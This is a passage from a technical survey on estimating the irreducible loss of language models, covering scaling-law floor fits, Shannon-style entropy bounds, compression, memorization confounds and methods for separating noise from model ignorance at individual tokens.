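The floor also fell, from 1.75 to 1.14, for the same reason as in the made-up example. When data is unlimited, the new formula's reducible loss falls in proportion to N^(−αk), or about N^(−0.23), compared with N^(−0.34) under the Chinchilla law. With a slower decline, the floor must be lower to match the same runs.

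The table lists the fitted floors for this grid and for the Chinchilla data. "Separate" means the Chinchilla law and "coupled" means the formula with k. The "cheap runs" are a subset that includes small models trained on varying amounts of data and larger models trained on little data.

| Runs | Fit | Formula | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues | Separate | 1.69 |
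| Chinchilla, reconstructed | Besiroglu and colleagues | Separate | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla, reconstructed | Videau and colleagues | Separate | 1.91 |
| Chinchilla, reconstructed | Videau and colleagues | Coupled | 1.85 |
| New grid, all fitted runs | Videau and colleagues | Separate | 1.75 |
| New grid, all fitted runs | Videau and colleagues | Coupled | 1.14 |
| New grid, cheap runs only | Videau and colleagues | Separate | 2.16 |
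| New grid, cheap runs only | Videau and colleagues | Coupled | 1.18 |

Even with the formula fixed, the floor for the reconstructed Chinchilla data depends on how the curve is fitted. Videau and colleagues held out the largest models and the longest runs, used a Huber penalty with δ = 0.05, and estimated a floor of 1.91. If that floor is correct, the model with a loss of 1.95 could improve by only 0.04 nats.

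The usual error bars don't show how much the estimated floor depends on the choice of formula. When Videau and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law to different parts of their grid's data, the estimated floor had a standard deviation of 0.02. Switching to the coupled formula moved the estimate by 0.61. Refitting shows how much the estimate depends on particular runs, but every refit assumes the same curve shape.

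The coupled formula's forecasts are better, but its floor isn't necessarily more reliable. On Farseer, it gave a floor of 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the Chinchilla law. A floor of 0.03 would mean that text is almost completely predictable. Videau and colleagues don't interpret it that way. They point out that none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible.

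More flexible methods can avoid choosing a formula, but they may not provide an estimate of the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a small neural network on the reconstructed Chinchilla data to predict loss from N and D. Its mean squared error on held-out runs was roughly half that of the Chinchilla law. The network can interpolate between runs, but it has no constant for the irreducible loss. When they fitted the Chinchilla law, they got a floor of 1.817, the same as Besiroglu and colleagues. This agreement suggests that the correction of the original optimizer error is sound, and that the remaining doubt is mainly about the formula and the choice of runs.

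### Varying size and data separately

The choice of runs can also make the parameters hard to tell apart. Suppose every model in a ladder trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N. If α and β happen to be equal, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α.

Only the sum in brackets affects the predictions, so we can't tell from the runs how much of the loss comes from limited size and how much from limited data. In practice, α and β are often close but not equal, so A and B can barely be distinguished. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard measure of this instability grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

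To test the practical effect, they trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters using two designs. One used 12 fixed ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of data, so the ratio varied freely. Across five corpora and four scaling formulas, the second design gave better predictions for unseen runs in 97.3% of comparisons.

This advantage may not carry over to larger models or other ladders. When Kricheli and colleagues compared equal-sized subsets of runs from public releases, the wider designs won only 47% of the time on five releases and 50% on all ten. The choice of ratios within the subsets differed from the original experiment, so the comparison isn't a direct test at larger scale, but it is a reason not to rely on the 97.3%.

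Their theory is about separating A from B and doesn't directly cover E. Wider coverage doesn't guarantee a plausible estimate of E either. In one fit to models trained on Wikipedia, the wide design produced an E of exactly zero, the lower bound set for the optimizer.

### Mapping the fits that remain possible

Since one best fit can be misleading, Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of predictions from fits that are nearly as good. Their method can prove that it hasn't missed any within a chosen search range. It works by dividing the possible parameter values into boxes:

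1. Rewrite the law so that raising any parameter can never lower the predicted loss of a run in the ladder. The lowest and highest corners of a box then give the smallest and largest predictions for each run.
2. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up the resulting penalties gives a minimum for the whole box.
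3. Discard boxes whose minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, and split the others into smaller boxes.
4. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A similar search then finds the highest and lowest predicted loss at a given scale among all fits within the tolerance, which gives a certified envelope. For a law with three parameters, computing each end of the envelope at a given scale took less than a minute. For the five-parameter Chinchilla law, certified envelopes at the tight tolerances needed required more compute than the researchers had. Their factors of 14 to 146 came from an ordinary search, so the true ranges are at least that wide.

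An envelope of this kind doesn't account for the slight differences in loss that a different random seed would have produced, and it covers only one formula. An envelope for the Chinchilla law wouldn't include the coupled formula's floor of 1.14 unless some version of the Chinchilla law also had that floor.

An option that takes less compute is to use more starting points, which usually finds better fits and narrows the range of alternatives that match them. But it doesn't always help. On the Llama 3 ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit from 32 starting points than from 3,125, because the smaller grid happened to include a better starting point.

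### Removing the floor from the fit

Videau and colleagues tried another approach, which they call dominated-pair fitting. They take two runs, where the first has at least as many parameters and as much data as the second, and also a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E. Under the Chinchilla law, for example,

L₂ − L₁ = (A/N₂^α + B/D₂^β) − (A/N₁^α + B/D₁^β).

If two runs have losses of 2.60 and 2.30, the difference is 0.30 whether the irreducible loss E is 1 or 2. The researchers fit A, B, α and β to the loss differences within all such pairs. They then estimate E by subtracting the fitted reducible loss from each run's observed loss and taking the median of the results.

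For the Chinchilla law, this often improved predictions for much larger runs, but some other predictions got worse. The table shows average errors.

| Runs to predict | Standard fit | Dominated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer: larger models and more data | 2.46% | 0.79% |
| New grid: larger models and more data | 5.17% | 3.67% |
| Farseer: more data only | 1.98% | 2.61% |
| Chinchilla: larger models only | 1.16% | 1.52% |

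The method was less reliable with the coupled formula. On the new grid, it reduced the error for the largest runs from 0.70% to 0.41%. But when the researchers fitted only the low-compute Farseer runs, the corresponding error rose from 1.57% to 5.87%.

The improvements suggest that a poorly determined floor had been distorting the rest of the Chinchilla fit, but they don't show that the final floor estimate is correct. That estimate still depends on how much reducible loss the formula assigns to each run, so if the formula declines too quickly, the estimated floor will be too high.

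### A floor for recent web text

A range of floors can be more useful than a single estimate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed a floor to compare disagreement among models with the models' total reducible loss. They put it at 0.317 nats per byte for English web text collected in August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that models had seen it in training. They used the same floor for all model families, rather than fitting one for each, and repeated their analysis across the range.

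The range matters more for strong models than for weak ones. The table shows reducible losses for two models from Delphi, an open model family. On this text, the smaller model had a loss of 0.665 nats per byte and the larger one 0.446.

| Assumed floor | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.405 | 0.186 | 54% |
| 0.317 | 0.348 | 0.129 | 63% |
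| 0.334 | 0.331 | 0.113 | 66% |

The larger model's loss is 0.219 nats per byte lower than the smaller model's, whichever floor is correct. But its remaining reducible loss could be anywhere from 0.113 to 0.186, so the highest estimate is about 65% above the lowest. For the smaller model, the difference is only 22%. If a future model reached 0.350 on the same text, its reducible loss would be between 0.016 and 0.090, more than a fivefold range. As models get closer to the floor, the fraction of reducible loss that remains becomes harder to estimate, unless estimates of the floor improve as well.

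Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the irreducible loss the most important limitation of their results. This uncertainty also affects the exponents in their scaling laws for loss, because changing the estimate of irreducible loss changes how quickly the rest of the loss appears to shrink.

### Good forecasts with an uncertain floor

Delphi also shows how well scaling laws can forecast the results of larger training runs, which is their main practical use. Will Held published a report on the Delphi family, *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*, in May 2026. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, the scaling law was fitted to 81 runs at seven levels of compute, the largest using 3.64 × 10^20 operations. Another seven runs tested the forecasts at up to 10^23 operations, nearly 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run.

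The same ladder was one of the four that Mlodozeniec and Frei could fit equally well with curves that gave very different forecasts. The two findings are compatible, because a successful forecast shows that the chosen curve was close to the truth over the tested range, but not that the original 81 runs were enough to rule out the alternatives. The larger runs can eliminate curves that don't fit them, but many floors may still be consistent with all the observations.

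On the Farseer grid, the formula with the less plausible floor predicted held-out losses more accurately. Videau and colleagues grouped runs by their ratio of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups. The coupled formula, whose floor on Farseer was an implausible 0.03, predicted the losses of these 112 runs with an average error of 0.60%. The Chinchilla law, which had a more believable floor of 0.45, had an average error of 2.34%.

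Developers can therefore predict the loss a planned model will reach without an accurate estimate of the irreducible loss, but they need one to calculate what fraction of the possible improvement is left.

### How training methods move the limit

Even a perfectly estimated E would be the limit only for models built and trained in a particular way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports experiments that trained models repeatedly on a small, fixed set of tokens. With strong regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its data, the loss approached a limit as models grew. Averaging the predictions of more and more separately trained models instead brought the loss toward a lower limit. Both limits were for the same text, so the higher one couldn't have been the text's entropy.

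Both limits also include some loss from the shortage of data, because with D fixed, the Chinchilla law approaches E + B/D^β as models grow. The comparison therefore doesn't reveal the true irreducible loss, but it shows that the loss at which a curve levels off can depend on the training method.

The estimated floor also depends on the model's design. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer networks with at most 100 tokens of context on educational web pages, and the Chinchilla law gave a floor of 2.80 nats per token. Making such a network wider and training it on more text would not let it use information from 500 tokens earlier, so the floor includes loss that a model with a longer context could remove.

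Training settings can also affect the curve. Videau and colleagues warn that settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, can alter how model size and data appear to interact. They think this may partly explain why the coupled formula helped a lot on their own runs but little on the Chinchilla data. If the settings become less suitable as models grow, the loss will level off too early and the fitted floor will be too high.

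Still, fitted floors do carry some information about the text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks on real web pages and on three kinds of artificial text with simpler patterns. They took the lowest constant from their fits as a rough estimate of each text's entropy:

| Source of the text | Estimated floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Random choices based only on the previous token | 5.40 |
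| A one-layer language model | 4.04 |
| A two-layer language model | 3.81 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 |

This order is expected, because the wider context helps predict the next token in real text but not in text where each token depends only on the one before it. However, the estimate for real text is higher than the 2.80 from the two-layer networks above, although both came from the same collection of web pages. Fitted floors may therefore be accurate enough to rank very different kinds of text, but not to estimate how much a model still has to learn.

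## Estimating irreducible loss from the text itself

Long before researchers fitted scaling laws, they measured the entropy of English without extrapolating over model size. Their methods need a text and a good predictor of it, which can be a person, a compression program or a language model. Most of these methods give bounds on the irreducible loss, so they can rule out a fitted floor that is too high but usually can't identify the correct one.

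The obvious way to estimate the entropy of English is to count how often sequences of letters occur. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used published letter frequencies to calculate the entropy of a letter given the letters before it. He got 4.14 bits with no earlier letters known, 3.56 with one and about 3.3 with two. Counting soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer, because there are about 200 trillion possible sequences of ten letters and spaces, and most of them never occur in any collection of text. Shannon therefore relied on people's knowledge of English instead.

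### Shannon's guessing game

In Shannon's guessing game, a player sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character until correct, then moves on to the following one. The possible characters are the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 characters, the player got 79 on the first guess and eight on the second, while eight took more than five guesses.

The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the list to reconstruct the text. The entropy per character therefore can't exceed the entropy of the guess counts. If qᵢ is the fraction of characters that took i guesses, then

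upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

lower bound = Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

Suppose a player needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%. The upper bound is 1.02 bits per character. The lower bound comes from the least uncertain situation that could produce these numbers, in which the next character is certain 70% of the time, one of two equally likely characters 10% of the time, and one of four equally likely characters 20% of the time. The average entropy is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 bits per character.

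Shannon took the test passages from a biography, *Jefferson the Virginian*. When players knew the previous 100 letters, the lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, the source of the common figure of about one bit. The lower bound strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, although Shannon's rough calculations suggested that human mistakes did not invalidate it. The sample was only about a hundred characters.

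Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, repeated the game online with 184 volunteers and recent news articles. They reported lower and upper bounds of 0.60 and 1.20 bits per character. The upper bound depends heavily on which sessions they counted. After they removed suspiciously good results, it was 1.83 with all remaining sessions, 1.20 without the worst 65%, and 0.33 without the worst 90%. Dropping careless players makes sense, but dropping too many sessions leaves mostly lucky players. The lower bound is looser than Shannon's method would give, because they used the simpler formula Σ qᵢ log₂ i.

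### Betting on the next letter

The guessing game ignores confidence. A correct first guess counts the same whether the player was 99% sure or 30% sure. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King addressed this by asking players to bet. A player divides some capital among the 27 characters, and the bet on the correct character pays 27 times the stake. If a player starts with one unit and has Sₙ after n characters, then in the long run

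entropy ≤ log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ.

*The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) presents this bound as a theorem. If a player always bets everything, the right-hand side is the average of −log₂ b, where b is the share of capital on the correct character. This is a language model's loss in bits, with bets in place of probabilities. Cover and King combined several players' bets on text from the Jefferson biography and got 1.25 bits per character, which requires the players' capital to double about 3.5 times per character.

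### Why every compressor gives an upper bound

A model's expected loss equals the entropy of the text plus a divergence that is never negative, so the loss is an upper bound on the entropy. The loss is also a compression rate. Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to store the text in about −log₂ p bits per token, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, and anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly.

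*LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to compress text. On lowercase Wikipedia text without punctuation, the model's loss was 0.7093 bits per character and the compressed file took 0.7101. On a book of Texas legends, the compressed file took 0.84 bits per character, compared with 2.80 for the standard compression program zlib.

Both LLaMA figures are well below Cover and King's 1.25, although they come from different texts. Lavreniuk and colleagues compared a model with human volunteers on the same news articles. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a loss of 0.72 bits per character, while the human upper bound was 1.20. The model, but not the volunteers, saw the original capital letters and punctuation, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

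An upper bound on entropy is useful only if it is low, so human guesses stopped being the best evidence once models predicted text better than people did. Models also assign a probability to every possible token and can score millions of tokens. Their better predictions also make the human lower bound less secure, because that bound assumes nearly perfect guessing and can exceed the true entropy if players guess badly.

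### Entropy keeps falling as context grows

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied how much earlier text the model could see. The table gives its loss in bits per character.

| Context | Wikipedia text | Book |
|---|---|---|
| 31 tokens | 0.914 | 1.092 |
| 127 tokens | 0.751 | 0.897 |
| 255 tokens | 0.724 | 0.862 |
| 511 tokens | 0.709 | 0.842 |

Shannon thought the entropy of English might level off at around 100 letters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) found no such plateau in web text. It tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, averaging over 30,000 passages. With 100 characters of context the losses were within Shannon's bounds, and they were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters.

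The model could predict a growing group of tokens almost with certainty, and it became less uncertain about other tokens. These two changes contributed about equally to the decline.

Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. This agreement makes the shape of the curve more credible, but doesn't show that the models had reached the entropy, since models of similar ability can miss the same patterns. The bound is probably looser at long contexts. When Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training, its loss settled quickly at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones.

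If the entropy per letter keeps falling as the context grows, the irreducible loss of English depends on the context length. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results and argued that the entropy per letter falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of known letters. Dębowski calls this dubious because it would mean that the beginning of a long text almost fully determines the rest. He considers a power-law decline toward a positive limit more reasonable. Scheibner and colleagues measured a much slower decline than the one Hilberg proposed.

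Another explanation is that a reader gradually works out what kind of text this is. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline to remaining uncertainty about the text's "grammar", the hidden rules that generate it. Using a simpler version of this idea, Scheibner and colleagues infer that, for at least some types of text, the remaining entropy must be less than half a bit per character once the reader knows the hidden property. They base this on the missing plateau, not on a measured loss.

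### Measuring the rate of decline

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ, the exponent from the opening section that describes how fast entropy falls with context. They trained models from scratch on increasingly large parts of one corpus and recorded the average loss with n tokens of context. Each loss is an upper bound on the entropy at that context length, and more training data tightens it. At small n, the curves for different amounts of data converged. The researchers then fitted a power law to the early part of the curve from the largest training set.

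The standard errors of the exponents were only 0.003 for the simple stories and 0.016 for Wikipedia. Several model designs gave similar curves, so the exponent seems to describe the text more than the model. But even with the largest training sets, the models could effectively use only a few tens of tokens of context. The fit also used the loss without subtracting a limit. If the entropy has a positive limit, the estimate of γ will be too low, for the same reason that leaving out the constant lowers the exponents of scaling laws.

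In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) score the same 32 tokens with C bytes of context and again with 2C bytes, then subtract one loss from the other. The difference is the gain from doubling the context, and any constant limit cancels, so they don't need to know its value. According to their theory, if text has a similar structure at every scale, the gain is proportional to C^(−η), so each doubling multiplies the gain by 2^(−η). They found this pattern in long documents with Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

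Any extrapolation depends heavily on the exponent η. Suppose the last measured doubling lowered the loss by 0.01 bits per byte. If η is 0.3, all further doublings together would lower it by only 0.043. If η is 0.1, they would lower it by 0.139. At η = 0, every doubling would bring the same gain, which can't continue forever because entropy can't be negative. The measured gain is a difference between two upper bounds, so it isn't itself a bound, and it will be too small if the model uses distant text poorly.

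### Splitting the total among tokens

An ordinary model tries to predict every token, including those that no one could predict. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, add a second network, an encoder, that reads the whole passage in advance and gives the predictor a short summary of it. The summary contains information about the answers, so its size has to count toward the total. In their main setup it has 64 numbers of 8 bits each for 1,024 tokens:

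64 × 8 ÷ 1,024 = 0.5 bits per token, or 0.347 nats.

On passages that filled the context, the predictor's loss was 2.297 nats per token after training on 32.8 billion tokens. Including the summary brought the total to 2.644, slightly worse than an ordinary model's 2.549. Badger and Neligeorge expected their design to overtake the ordinary model after about 46 billion tokens.

They estimate the figure for one token by subtraction. They compute the total for a passage that ends with the token, and subtract the total for the same passage without it. If both summaries are the same size, their costs cancel. Formally, this uses the chain rule of entropy:

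H(last token | earlier tokens) = H(whole passage) − H(earlier tokens).

A less compute-intensive version with a single model explained only 33% of the variation in an ordinary model's token losses. This doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because the ordinary model's losses aren't the true entropies either. The bigger problem is that the method estimates the loss on the token that actually came next, not the entropy over all possible next tokens. As with the biased coin in the opening section, even a perfect estimate would be higher after an unlikely outcome than after a likely one, although the entropy is the same. These estimates are more useful when averaged over many tokens.

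### Genre and tokenizer

A loss floor measured on one kind of text doesn't transfer to another. Scheibner and colleagues found clearly higher losses on poetry than on web pages or Wikipedia, and the loss on poetry seemed to level off. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) found that losses rose from children's stories to general fiction to poetry. On 925 stories from Reddit, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.56 nats per token.

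Zhong and colleagues also tried to derive the entropy from a text's structure. They imagined splitting a story at random into at most four parts, then splitting each part in the same way until only single tokens remained. The entropy of this process is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured loss. But many different stories could share the same set of splits, so the match may be a coincidence, and it doesn't bound the entropy in either direction.

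Tokenizers complicate comparisons of context length as well as loss. In the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, 1,000 tokens covered about 3,600 characters of poetry with one tokenizer and 4,800 characters of web text with another. Valmeekam and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently regular source, dividing a per-token bound by the average token length gives a valid per-character bound. Removing punctuation and capital letters, however, changes the text and therefore its entropy.

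### Memorized text

The argument that loss is an upper bound assumes that the model hasn't already seen the text. A model that has memorized a page can predict it almost perfectly, while a new reader still faces its full entropy. Suppose the entropy of a test text is 0.75 bits per byte. If a model has memorized 10% of it and has a loss of 0.05 there and 0.80 elsewhere, its average is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.725 bits per byte.

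The supposed upper bound is now below the true entropy, and nothing in the average reveals the mistake.

Valmeekam and colleagues warned that their Wikipedia result was probably too optimistic because LLaMA's training data included Wikipedia. They chose the Texas book because Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had just added it. The loss was 0.13 bits per character higher on the book, but the genre also changed, so the gap doesn't measure memorization. The book was first published in 1924, so parts of it could have been online elsewhere. Similar doubts apply to the 0.54 bits per byte that Badger and Neligeorge cite for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of training text.

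A good loss on new text doesn't rule out memorization of training text. Badger and Neligeorge argue that if a model's loss on its training data falls below the entropy, its loss on new data must exceed the entropy by at least as much. This isn't true in general. For example, a model could start each document by splitting its probability equally between one memorized document and the true distribution of documents. Its total loss on the memorized document would be at most one bit, which could be thousands of bits below the entropy. On a new document, its expected total loss would be only one bit above the entropy.

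The safest remedy is to test on text written after the model's training data was collected. Lavreniuk and colleagues used news published from August 2025 onward for this reason, and Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC articles. Lavreniuk and colleagues still suspected overfitting because the best models came close to the human lower bound, but this is weak evidence because the true entropy may also be close to that bound.

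New text, such as a news article, may mention an election result that was unknown when the model's training ended. However well the model was trained, the winner's name is then much harder for it to predict than for someone reading the article that week, who already knows the result.

### Text with a known entropy

The most direct way to check a method is to apply it to artificial text from a source whose entropy can be calculated. Take a source that produces only A and B. After an A, the next letter is A with probability 0.9. After a B, it is B with probability 0.6. In the long run, 80% of the letters are A, so the entropy is

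0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 0.971 = 0.569 bits per letter,

where 0.469 and 0.971 are the entropies after A and after B. A model that knows only how common the letters are would have a loss of 0.722. If a trained model scores 0.600 on a long new sample, about 0.031 bits of that is reducible. On real text, the same score would be only an upper bound.

*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* applies a related check to the guessing game by having a compression program play it on Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The program's own probabilities gave a loss of 2.06 bits per character, and its guess counts gave bounds of 1.42 and 2.45. The correct value, 2.06, was 62.5% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one. Applying the same percentage to Shannon's bounds would give an estimate of about 1.04 bits. But with only the first 10,000 characters of the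 novel, the correct value was 91% of the way up, which would imply 1.23. The check tests only how guesses are converted into bounds, so it doesn't show how close the program came to the novel's true entropy.

Estimating entropy accurately for a simple source doesn't show that the same method works for language. In the example above, only the previous letter matters, so the entropy stops falling after one letter of context. Estimates for language can go wrong if they similarly assume that only nearby text matters. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) used an estimator designed for sources with limited memory, and estimated that the best language models of the time were at least 0.89 bits per word above the limit. If distant words matter more than the estimator can detect, the true gap is larger.

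Artificial grammars offer a harder test. *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026) studies texts generated by random grammars with nested structure, somewhat like phrases within sentences. If the grammar is unambiguous and its last step is deterministic, the text has the same entropy as the choices that produced it, and researchers can estimate that entropy separately. The loss of a model trained on such text should approach that value. Success would show that the method can handle nested structure, but real text may still contain patterns that the grammar lacks.

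### The estimates in one unit

The table converts the main estimates to bits per byte. Plain English characters take one byte each. Ukrainian letters take two, and the conversion uses an assumed average of 1.85 bytes per character, including spaces. For the Reddit stories, it uses an assumed 4.03 characters per token, the average that Scheibner and colleagues found for narrative text with a Llama 3.2 model. For the web pages that Badger and Neligeorge used, it uses their figure of 3.92 bytes per token.

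The rows differ because of the text and the context as well as the quality of the predictor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed a floor of 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits per byte) for recent web text. That is compatible with what Scheibner and colleagues inferred, but neither figure is a direct measurement.

| Estimate | Text | Context | Bits per byte | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, people guessing | Jefferson biography | 100 characters | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower and upper bounds |
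| Shannon's bounds, adjusted using the Hardy test | Jefferson biography | 100 characters | 1.04 | Point estimate |
| Cover and King, people betting | Jefferson biography | Earlier text of the book | 1.25 | Upper bound |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues, people guessing | Ukrainian news | 70 to 110 characters | 0.32 to 0.65 | Lower and upper bounds |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Ukrainian news | 70 to 200 characters | 0.39 | Upper bound |
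| Valmeekam and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia | 511 tokens | 0.71 | Upper bound, unreliable if memorized |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Texas legends | 511 tokens | 0.84 | Upper bound |
| Zhong and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Reddit stories | Up to about 2,500 tokens | 0.92 | Upper bound |
| Zhong and colleagues, random splitting | Reddit stories | Not applicable | 0.90 | Point estimate |
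| Badger and Neligeorge, ordinary model | Web pages | Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.94 | Upper bound |
| Badger and Neligeorge, model with encoder | Web pages | 1,024 tokens, plus a summary | 0.97 | Upper bound |
| Scheibner and colleagues, four models | Web pages | About 10,000 characters | Under 0.5 | Inference from the missing plateau |

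## Telling noise from ignorance at a single token

An estimate of a whole text's entropy doesn't show which of its tokens are unpredictable. Setting the noise aside requires judging each token separately, with very little evidence for each one. A passage of a few dozen words usually appears only once in the corpus, followed by a single token, which isn't enough to estimate the probabilities that produced it.

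Dividing the loss on a single token into noise and ignorance takes knowledge from outside the corpus, as Arora and Goyal concluded. Researchers call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic.

More data of the same kind can't distinguish noise from ignorance. Suppose a million coins, each with its own serial number, are tossed once each. Either every coin is fair, or half always land heads and half always land tails, with no pattern in the serial numbers. The list of results would have about 500,000 heads in both cases, and no test on it could tell them apart. Tossing each coin a second time would, because fair coins repeat their first result only half the time and fixed coins always repeat it.

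Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) state in *Experts Don't Cheat* that with only one answer per question, it is impossible to tell how close a model is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about them. Ordinary text rarely contains a second answer to the same question, so most methods use a substitute, such as a stronger model, a hint in the prompt or another training run.

### Calibrated but ignorant

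Accurate uncertainty estimates are not enough to tell noise from ignorance. A model's estimates are accurate in this sense, or calibrated, if, among all the contexts where it makes the same prediction, outcomes occur at the predicted rates. For example, when it gives a token a 70% probability, that token comes next 70% of the time.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show what follows from this. Group the contexts by the model's prediction, q. Within each group the outcomes follow q, so the average loss is −Σ q(y) ln q(y), which is the entropy of q. Averaging over the groups gives

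loss = average entropy of the model's predictions.

A calibrated model's entropy therefore shows how large its loss will be, before anyone sees the next token. It doesn't show how that loss divides, because the same quantity also equals

entropy of the next token given the context + information in the context that the prediction leaves out.

The second term, the reducible loss, can be very large even in a perfectly calibrated model, such as one that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language. With the million coins, a 50/50 prediction is calibrated whether the coins are fair or fixed, and its entropy and loss are both 0.693 nats. All of that loss is reducible if the coins are fixed, and none of it is if they are fair.

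Real models are close to calibrated on single tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the output probabilities of 45 public models without using the context, which cut the loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%. In their own small character-level models, the gain was under 1% of the estimated reducible loss. A more flexible adjustment might reduce the loss further, but these results suggest that most reducible loss comes from missing information rather than poorly calibrated probabilities.

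The equality between entropy and loss holds only for contexts from real text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The entropy per token rose as the generated text got longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. On articles and stories, the gap between the two grew almost as much for the larger models as for the smaller ones.

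### Asking a stronger model

If a small model is unsure about a token and a larger one is confident, the token was probably predictable. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, turned this idea into a labeling rule. They selected tokens where the small model's entropy fell within a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits, and ran the large model on the same text. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labeled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the large model's entropy fell within the same range as the small model's, they labeled the uncertainty as noise. In their main test they left out the tokens in between.

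To keep memorized text from distorting the labels, they tested the LLaMA models on Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to test whether those activations already contained the label. To rule out shortcuts, they used equal numbers of both labels and matched the two groups on the tokens that came just before. They trained the probes in the table only on Wikipedia. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random "ignorance" token above a random "noise" token, so guessing scores 0.5.

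| Small and large model | Test text | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Wikipedia | 86% | 0.94 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | Question-and-answer forums | 80% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | Computer code | 75% | 0.82 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | European Parliament proceedings | 71% | 0.79 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | Wikipedia | 79% | 0.87 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | Computer code | 62% | 0.67 |

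The best cutoff on the small model's own entropy was right only 54% of the time for the LLaMA pair on Wikipedia. So the network's activations contain information about predictability that its output entropy doesn't. The results on other kinds of text make it less likely that the probe had just learned word patterns from Wikipedia, although Pythia's score on code is not far above guessing.

The task is harder in practice than in this test. When Ahdritz and colleagues put the in-between tokens back, accuracy for LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from 85% to about 75%. Real text also doesn't contain equal numbers of both labels. Suppose ignorance explains 10% of a model's uncertain tokens, and a probe classifies 85% of each kind correctly. Out of 100 uncertain tokens, it would correctly flag 8.5 as ignorance and wrongly flag 13.5, so most of its flags would be mistakes.

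The reference model's own ignorance sets a more basic limit. A model's excess loss on a token is its loss minus the reference model's loss on the same token. Averaged over the true probabilities,

excess loss = model's reducible loss − reference model's reducible loss.

Subtracting the reference model's loss cancels the entropy, as in a comparison of two checkpoints, but it also cancels any ignorance the two models share. If the model has a reducible loss of 0.8 nats and the reference has 0.7, the excess loss is 0.1 nats and the other 0.7 looks like noise. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models' ignorance introduces errors into the labels. Their rule also depends only on whether the large model is confident, not on whether it is right.

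### Feeding a guess back to the model

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need a larger model. Suppose a text begins "Vänern is the largest lake in" and the model is torn between several countries. The test has four steps:

1. Take the model's most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a prompt from the passage, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the passage again.
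3. Record the entropy of the model's prediction at the end of this prompt.
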